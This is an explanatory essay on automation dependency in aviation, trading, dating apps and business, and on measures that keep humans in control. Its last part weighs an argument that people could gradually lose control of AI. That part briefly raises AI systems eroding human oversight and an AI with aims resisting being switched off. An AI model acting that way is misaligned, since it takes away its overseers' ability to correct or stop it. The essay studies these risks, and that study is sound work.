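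The panel's study eventually appeared as ICAO Circular 361. A July 2025 paper that the United States and the pilots' federation IFALPA submitted to ICAO reports that the study found concerns about how training and airline operations treat manual and automated flight. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, describes what is probably the same work. That work found that training had not kept up with cockpit technology, leaving many pilots too reliant on automation and lacking basic hand-flying skills.

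Automation dependency was still on the panel's work programme in spring 2025, according to *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)* (Straume, 2025). A year later, the panel's remit still included reviewing this dependency and possible remedies (Straume, 2026). The call therefore led to a study and continuing discussion, but apparently not yet to a binding standard. Progress in the United States was not especially fast either. In 2016 an advisory committee urged airlines, in the FAA's *Recommendation 16-10*, to make pilots expect to practise flying by hand, and the FAA published its guidance six years later.

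### Why simulators and penalties can get in the way

Simulators let pilots practise engine failures and stalls that would be too dangerous in a real aircraft. But pilots often know what is coming, and the FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's skill at anything else. The agency suggests less predictable tasks, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without a flight director or automatic thrust.

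A small experiment supports this. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise handling control problems in a simulator. The half who trained on varied, unpredictable problems did better in a surprise test afterwards. Pilots seem to want such training. In IATA's survey, 92% thought training should put more emphasis on unexpected changes between automatic and manual flight, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*.

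Even a varied simulator session lacks some of the difficulties of real flights. Advani, whose company surveyed airlines about manual flying, told Halldale that simulators are forgiving and cannot fully reproduce real weather, traffic, fatigue and surprise. He also thinks pilots build confidence mainly on real flights.

One difficulty with testing pilots more often is that instructors have to agree on what good flying is. The July 2025 paper to ICAO reports an informal survey in which IFALPA's pilots and instructors said that grading differed within and between airlines. According to Halldale's *Preparing Pilots for Pressure*, Michael Varney, who runs a training company, argues that many programmes meant to develop pilots have turned into assessments. He sells an alternative, so he has an interest in saying this, but pilots who are being graded do have a reason to avoid what they most need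 to practise.

Flight data monitoring can discourage practice in the same way. Suppose the software flags 1% of approaches flown on autopilot and 5% of those flown by hand. A pilot who makes 100 approaches a year gets about one flag by always using the autopilot and three by flying half of them manually. A manager who ranks pilots by flags will rate the one who practises as worse. EASA wants airlines to monitor how manual flying affects the number and size of deviations. This is reasonable if airlines compare hand-flown approaches with each other and use the results for training.

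### Deciding before seeing the machine's advice

Reviewers who see the machine's answer first tend to adopt it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with advice they believed came from AI. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the advice was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

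One remedy is to make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar designs in 2021. They asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice and others had to click to see it. As a group, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations alone did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

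Deciding first can also lead people to reject good advice. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower.

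Whether the design helps therefore depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 100 are wrong. If deciding first makes reviewers reject an additional 20% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones, it prevents 20 errors and causes 27. If 300 answers were wrong, the same rates would prevent 60 errors and cause 21.

A firm could also use the design on a random tenth of cases. That would limit the cost, keep reviewers in practice and show how well they do the task unaided.

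### Planting known errors

People miss rare things partly because they stop expecting them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did. The group later found that people missed fewer targets after short bursts of images in which targets were common and each answer got feedback.

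Airport screening software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether they caught the fake. Screeners see targets more often as a result, and airports can measure how many each screener misses.

A business could do the same with invoices or loan files. If a reviewer checks 500 invoices a day and the firm plants five false ones among them each day, it will have about 100 results after four working weeks, enough to estimate the reviewer's miss rate to within about ten percentage points. The firm has to pay for the extra checking and make sure no planted invoice gets paid. It also needs realistic errors, such as an invoice from a supplier that does not exist.

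Letting people experience failures during training has a similar effect. In a 2008 study by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people used a diagnostic aid to run a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. This is encouraging because instructions generally do not prevent automation bias. Seeing a failure may convince people more than a warning does.

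### Limits, halts and someone who can stop the system

Limits stop a system before anyone has worked out what is wrong. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute, so a $300 million cap on them would have stopped the program in about two minutes.

A cap on order size works only if it blocks orders that exceed it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024, partly because it had no limit that would have rejected the whole order.

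Spending limits for AI agents work the same way, but they mainly protect the owner. The small budgets that Bottleneck Labs gave its agents did not stop them from billing strangers. To protect other people, a firm also has to limit what an agent can send, sign or promise.

Exchanges halt trading to give people time to think. During the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, share prices fell sharply within minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices stabilised soon after trading resumed. The official inquiry found that the pause had reduced the pressure to sell and brought in buyers, but we cannot tell from a single case what would have happened without it.

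American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, except late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Exchanges halted trading under these rules four times in March 2020.

Badly chosen limits can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. As prices approached a limit, investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell sooner. The two thresholds were also so close together that the market could reach the second almost as soon as it reopened. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators dropped the system within a week.

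Somebody must be able to stop the system when it fails in a way that no limit covers. Since 2018, European Union rules have required trading firms that use algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Compliance staff must have direct access to this "kill" function or to the people who control it. The people who can use it may still hesitate if their managers treat an unnecessary stop as a mistake. A firm can reduce this hesitation by agreeing in advance which signs justify a stop and accepting that some stops will be false alarms.

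### Rehearsing work without the system

A fallback plan is more likely to work if people have used it. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, its 35,000 employees switched to pen and paper. Staff ran some plants by hand, in a few cases with help from retired workers who still remembered how. Other production lines had to stop, and the attack cost the company tens of millions of pounds.

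A drill can reveal missing skills before an outage does. A supermarket could have staff order one department's stock by hand for a day each month and compare the result with the software's order. If each drill cost $500 in lost profit, a year of drills would cost $6,000. They would be good value only if a long outage would cost much more than all the drills held between outages. EU rules that have applied since January 2025 require banks and other financial firms to test their plans for computer failures at least once a year. There is little controlled evidence on how well such drills work, and an announced test of a plan on paper probably reveals much less than switching a system off.

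Dating app users need a different kind of fallback because they face no sudden failure. EU law requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options for changing them. These explanations help a user who has set a filter too narrowly, but not a user the software has misjudged. An app could also show a few random profiles, labelled as random, so that users see some of the people the ranking leaves out. If users like 5% of ranked profiles and 3% of random ones, making one profile in ten random would reduce likes from 5 to 4.8 per 100 profiles.

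Users also need to be able to leave without losing money, though making it easy to leave reduces a company's revenue somewhat. In August 2025 Match Group agreed to pay $14 million to settle US charges that it had, among other things, made subscriptions hard to cancel. It also agreed to simplify cancellation.

### Making the machine handle the failure

All these measures assume that a capable person is available. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved for a light aircraft in 2020, can land the plane if the pilot is incapacitated. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically when it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on distance, weather, fuel and runway length. It then flies there, announces the planned landing by radio, lands, brakes and stops the engines.

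The first reported use of Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland switched on. The aircraft's operator said the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but chose to leave the system on. It landed them safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The automatic radio messages wrongly reported that the pilot was incapacitated.

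The landing showed that the system can complete a real emergency flight. It was a less demanding test than a flight with only passengers aboard, because two pilots were watching and could have taken over. Showing with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 999 times in 1,000 would take about 3,000 landings without a failure.

### Airliners with fewer pilots

Better automation has also raised the question of whether airliners need two pilots at the controls throughout a flight. EASA commissioned research on letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies, and on the more ambitious idea of flying the whole trip with one pilot. Either arrangement would have to be at least as safe as today's flights.

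Researchers led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR could not show that airliners would be as safe with one pilot at the controls, either during cruise or for the whole flight, as they are with two (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, 2025). The main problems were that a lone pilot could become incapacitated, tired or drowsy, and would have nobody to check their actions (AFM.aero, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025).

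That headline overstates EASA's conclusion. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA concluded equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, and that more research and new technology would be needed. This does not show that flying with fewer pilots is dangerous. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

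An old calculation used in setting pilots' medical standards helps explain what the second pilot contributes. Suppose a pilot has a 1% chance of sudden incapacitation in a year, or about one in a million per hour. If it is dangerous only during the 10% of flight time near the ground, and the other pilot fails to take over one time in 100, the chance of an accident is

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

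The usual limit for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems is one in a billion per hour. With only one pilot, incapacitation at any point in the flight would be fatal unless the aircraft landed itself. To stay within that limit, automatic landing would have to succeed 999 times in 1,000, in any weather and after any diversion.

A resting pilot can only partly substitute for one at the controls. The captain of Air France 447 was resting when the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft had stalled by the time he returned to the cockpit.

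### When removing the human is safer

It makes sense to leave a failure to the machine when a person could not respond in time and the machine can reliably detect the failure and take a safe action that engineers have tested. Military jets meet these conditions when a pilot loses consciousness in a dive. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with software that pulls the aircraft up just before it would hit the ground, and credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. The software acts only at the last moment, so it rarely interferes with normal flying.

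Stopping trading is also safe in most cases. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its automatic systems have to keep working after a fault, usually through duplicate parts. Suppose each of three sensors has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the system can cope with losing one. If failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two is about three in 100 million. But if 1% of failures affect all three sensors at once, the chance rises to about one in a million, more than 30 times as high. Ice on Air France 447's airspeed probes was one such shared cause.

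If safety then depends on designers having foreseen what could go wrong, removing the human only moves the dependence. An automatic landing system needs correct airport data, working sensors and reliable satellite signals, so passengers depend on the people who update and maintain them. Those people have more time than a pilot and can test their work, but one of their mistakes can affect every aircraft that uses the system, rather than a single flight as a pilot's would. As failures become rare, engineers also lose practice at diagnosing them, and a company may cut the team that understands an old system because the system has worked for years.

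### Matching the measure to the failure

The table shows how these measures apply to failures that need a response within seconds or minutes, failures that leave hours or days to respond, and failures that the people affected may never notice.

| Measure | Fast failure | Slow failure | Invisible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular manual practice | Essential if a person must take over | Useful, though people may have time to relearn | Helps only if people compare their results with the machine's |
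| Deciding before seeing advice | Too slow | Useful where the machine errs often | Useful on a random sample of cases |
| Planted errors | Useful in training | Useful for routine review | Reveals what reviewers miss, if the errors are realistic |
| Hard limits and automatic halts | Best protection where stopping is safe | Useful as a backstop | Little help, since nothing crosses a limit |
| A named person who can stop the system | Works only with signs agreed in advance | Works well | Works only after someone finds evidence of harm |
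| Rehearsed fallback | Must be ready at once | Best protection | Gives people an alternative once they suspect a problem |
| Visible criteria, random samples and easy exit | Little help | Some help | Best protection for dating app users |
| Automatic recovery | Best where stopping is impossible and engineers have tested the response | Rarely necessary | Little help, since the machine does not detect the failure either |

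## Does this dependence show how people could lose control of AI?

Evidence from aviation, dating and business supports parts of an argument that people could gradually lose control of AI. Delegating to machines often helps in all three fields, and some skills fade afterwards. The evidence that competition forces everyone to delegate is weaker. People have not permanently lost the ability to change how they use automation in any of these fields.

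### The argument step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Combined with later work on human skill and oversight, their argument has four steps:

1. People and organisations delegate decisions to AI because it pays.
2. Delegation erodes their skills and their alternatives, which makes it harder to go back.
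3. Competition punishes those who hold back, so cautious organisations delegate too.
4. People can therefore keep formal authority over decisions while losing the practical ability to make, check or change them.

Kulveit and colleagues are the main source for the first and third steps. They expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. They also expect people to stop training for work they think AI will soon do, which would erode skills before AI had taken over that work.

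For the second step, Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, propose that people give up their autonomy in many small exchanges, none of which feels like a loss. The conclusion appears in Kulveit's paper and in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. For example, a parliament might still vote on every law even though AI had drafted the laws and members needed AI to explain them.

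Kulveit and colleagues then extend the argument to society as a whole. Firms need workers and paying customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives institutions a reason to serve people even when nobody forces them to. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their taxpayers and tend to be less answerable to them. If AI did most of the work, many institutions could stop needing people at the same time, and the richest could use their money to influence the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence permanently, and might even die out.

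### How each step fares in the three fields

The first step has the best support. Software can reorder 20,000 products a day, and a dating app can find possible partners a user would never have met. But people don't delegate everything they could. Few technology executives fully trust AI agents with essential processes, and most of the businesses that agents have run lost money. People may delegate more if agents become profitable.

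The evidence for the second step is mixed. Pilots with less recent practice flew less precisely by hand, and one firm's accountants could not carry out a process that their software had automated. However, the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after they stopped using AI, and pilots returning from long absences regained their manual flying quickly. Margondai and colleagues accept that relearning a skill is faster than learning it the first time. They worry that someone may need the skill before there is time to relearn it, which is a serious problem in a cockpit but a minor one in a stockroom.

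Alternatives can disappear even if skills do not, as when someone deletes a dating app but most other single people keep using theirs.

AI agents could also erode oversight in a way that an autopilot can't. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a tired reviewer may approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim. Training on those approvals would produce more output of that kind, which is harder to review properly. This mechanism is plausible, but they describe it only as potential and have not measured it.

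A hypothetical example shows both the strength and the weakness of the third step. Suppose a fallback costs a firm 3% of its revenue each year. Without one, the firm has a 5% chance each year of a failure that costs 80% of a year's revenue, or 4% a year on average, so the fallback is worth having. But a rival without one has a 77% chance of getting through five years with no failure, and in each of those years it can charge lower prices or report higher profits. Investors may well prefer the rival. In the other 23% of cases, the firm without a fallback has a failure and loses out to its competitors, as Knight Capital did.

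Regulation can weaken this pressure. No airline can undercut the others by flying with one pilot, because the rules require two. The pressure may be stronger in ordinary office work, where few such rules exist. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that office workers will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, while their work drifts away from what their human members value, the drift could spread without any firm choosing it.

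The fourth step has happened only locally and for a limited time. The 737 MAX pilots were formally in command while software they barely knew about pushed the nose down. Knight's managers had the authority to stop their program but took about 45 minutes to do it. In both cases, outsiders could still act. Regulators grounded the MAX until Boeing had changed the software, and investors rescued Knight.

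*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. Delegating decisions does not by itself meet that test, and nothing in aviation, online dating or business comes close to meeting it.

### A mathematical model of human skill and AI

Jolakoski and colleagues have tried to work out what long-term AI use could do to people's abilities. Their model describes an average person with two numbers. *X* is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and *Y* is crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. Both use a scale like that of an IQ test, on which 100 is average. Without AI, they change each year at these rates:

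d*X*/d*t* = 8.37 − 0.244*X* + 0.125*Y*

d*Y*/d*t* = 2.13 − 0.155*Y* + 0.161*X*

The negative terms lower each ability, and the last term in each equation means that reasoning and knowledge support each other. Over time, reasoning settles at about 88 and knowledge at about 105.

In the model, AI changes the multipliers of *X* and *Y*. Each change equals its maximum times *R*⁴/(*R*⁴ + 1), where *R* is AI's capability divided by the person's. The researchers estimate *R* at 0.54, which gives 8% of the maximum change. If AI matched the person, the change would be 50% of the maximum. The researchers therefore assume that AI's influence on people grows steeply as its capability approaches theirs.

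Whether AI leaves people better or worse off depends on how much it harms and helps them. Suppose AI can strengthen the downward pull on reasoning by up to 50% but can also increase how much reasoning adds to knowledge. The table shows the long-term change in points.

| Maximum increase in what reasoning adds to knowledge | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 70% | −2.1 | +3.4 |
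| 120% | +2.3 | +12.2 |

Knowledge and reasoning both fall if AI helps knowledge by a smaller percentage than it harms reasoning. Both rise only if the help is at least 1.89 times the harm, because AI harms reasoning directly here and helps it only indirectly, through knowledge.

The model can also produce a tipping point, where a small further improvement in AI leaves knowledge with no stable level above zero. If AI weakens only what reasoning contributes to knowledge, the tipping point occurs only if AI's maximum effect is at least 1.23 times that contribution, meaning that AI at full strength would more than cancel it. If AI instead made knowledge interfere with reasoning, the two could rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years.

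Researchers have measured few of the quantities behind these results. The figure for the AI's capability comes from real test scores, but of a 2025 model that is well behind current ones. The pattern of ageing follows earlier studies, although Jolakoski and colleagues chose the exact numbers to produce a typical path from age 20 to 60. Nobody has measured how AI affects the multipliers, which determine whether people decline or improve, so the researchers tried different values. They know of no record that follows people's abilities over several years of AI use.

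The model therefore shows that either lasting decline or lasting improvement is possible, depending on the assumptions. It contains no firms, competition or governments, so it is relevant only to the second step of the argument.

In a randomised experiment that Jolakoski and colleagues cite, nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did about 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without it. A version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor, with safeguards, improved practice results even more and did not significantly harm exam results. The tool's design clearly mattered, but one exam is weak evidence about the effects of ten years' use.

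### Objections and replies

An autopilot has a narrow task and no aims of its own, so it may be a poor guide to AI that makes plans. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on AI having aims, because firms and governments following their own incentives would be enough for people to lose control. The narrow task is a more serious difference. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do both. Aviation only shows what happens when people hand over part of a job and keep the judgement around it, so it leaves open what would happen if they handed over the judgement too, and whether a system with aims would resist being switched off.

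Another objection is that flying became much safer as it became more automated, which is good evidence that people can depend heavily on machines without disaster. But aviation's safety also rests on certification before use, independent accident investigation and trained crews whom airlines test regularly. Most uses of AI have none of these. A company can usually replace the model behind a product without asking a regulator, and nobody investigates most of the model's mistakes. Aviation also had decades to learn from visible crashes, while a wrongly refused loan may never be discovered.

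People can also be very safe without having control, as airline passengers are. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. Accident rates would not measure that loss of control.

People have also long depended on technologies whose work they cannot do by hand. Plato had Socrates warn that writing would make people forgetful, and Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that such fears have repeatedly proved unfounded. They argue that AI differs because it can replace judgement, companies often design it to maximise use, and it can learn its users' habits while they practise less. Dating apps already partly share the last two features, so AI's ability to replace judgement is probably the most important difference.

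People can depend on a system without losing control of it. Hardly anyone can repair a power grid, for example, but engineers can, and the engineers and their customers need each other equally.

Dependence becomes a loss of control when nobody is able to do the repair, or when the people who are able to do it no longer have a reason to listen. Margondai and colleagues similarly consider an individual's delegation a problem only if the person prefers it, can no longer do the task adequately and denies having lost anything. The 30 airline pilots who overrated their own flying came close to meeting the last two conditions.

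Regulators can also require companies to have a way to stop a system or work without it, as the EU already does for trading firms and banks. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that the more such rules cost, the more firms will try to get around them, and that countries with strict rules may fall behind countries without them. They therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. Such rules can also be delayed, as when the EU postponed its oversight duties for recruitment and credit systems, though it did not repeal them.

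Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that gradual scenarios include the feedback that worsens the loss of control but leave out the feedback that could slow it. People who lose work or influence may organise, as American screenwriters did in 2023 when they demanded rules on AI. Countries also differ, so Europe, China and the United States are unlikely to lose control in the same way at the same time. Jedlička expects serious social conflict rather than a smooth loss of control.

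This is a strong objection to the claim that the process would be global and unopposed. But workers in past conflicts had power partly because employers and governments needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove that need and help governments predict and suppress protest. The disagreement depends largely on how far and how quickly AI can replace people. Airlines, dating companies and shops still need people as staff and customers, so they offer little evidence either way.

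### The public dispute of November 2026

AI company leaders argued in public that month about how much authority people should hand to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and compared the employees' reasoning to the argument that refusing to use self-driving cars becomes hard to defend once they are demonstrably safer.

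Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

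Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought such automation could save lives, but that companies might need to slow or stop it where it threatened severe job losses or let AI develop new AI without enough human supervision.

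Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Axios stood by its original report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

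Amodei's distinction is useful because a country that lets software drive its cars can still vote to ban the software. It also helps reconcile some of his earlier remarks with his reply, since a life-critical case can be a single task, such as pulling a jet out of a dive. But the argument that people could lose control gradually is about the combined effect of many tasks. A government that delegated enough tasks such as drafting laws, scoring borrowers and selecting families for fraud checks could find that AI was doing much of the governing.

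The dispute is better evidence of what these leaders want people to think they believe than of what will happen. All of their companies sell systems that take over more work, and Castro suggests they differ less in practice than in what they say. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September.

### What would count for or against the argument

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. These would show how much people delegate, but not whether they could take the decisions back. The table adds observations that would test the later steps.

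| What to observe | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People's unaided skills over several years of AI use | A lasting decline that practice does not soon reverse | Stable skills, or quick recovery |
| Firms that keep human review and a fallback | They lose out to firms without them, even after failures | They do as well or better |
| Attempts to switch off or replace important AI systems | Organisations have the authority but cannot manage it | They manage it in an acceptable time |
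| Rules that require oversight | Governments weaken them as AI becomes more valuable | The rules hold and spread |
| Workers' share of national income | It falls steadily, and citizens' political influence falls with it | It stays near its long-term level, about 60% in the United States |

Margondai and colleagues predict more specifically that a person's unaided performance will hold up for a while as delegation increases, then drop sharply past some threshold. A steady decline would refute the threshold, though not the wider argument. Researchers would have to follow individuals to test this, because a group's average can fall smoothly even when each member loses the skill abruptly, if they lose it in different years.

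Some of this evidence could arrive too late. By the time workers' share of income had fallen far, they might already have lost much of their bargaining power. Organisations can test now whether they can switch off an important system, while they still have people who remember how to do the work.
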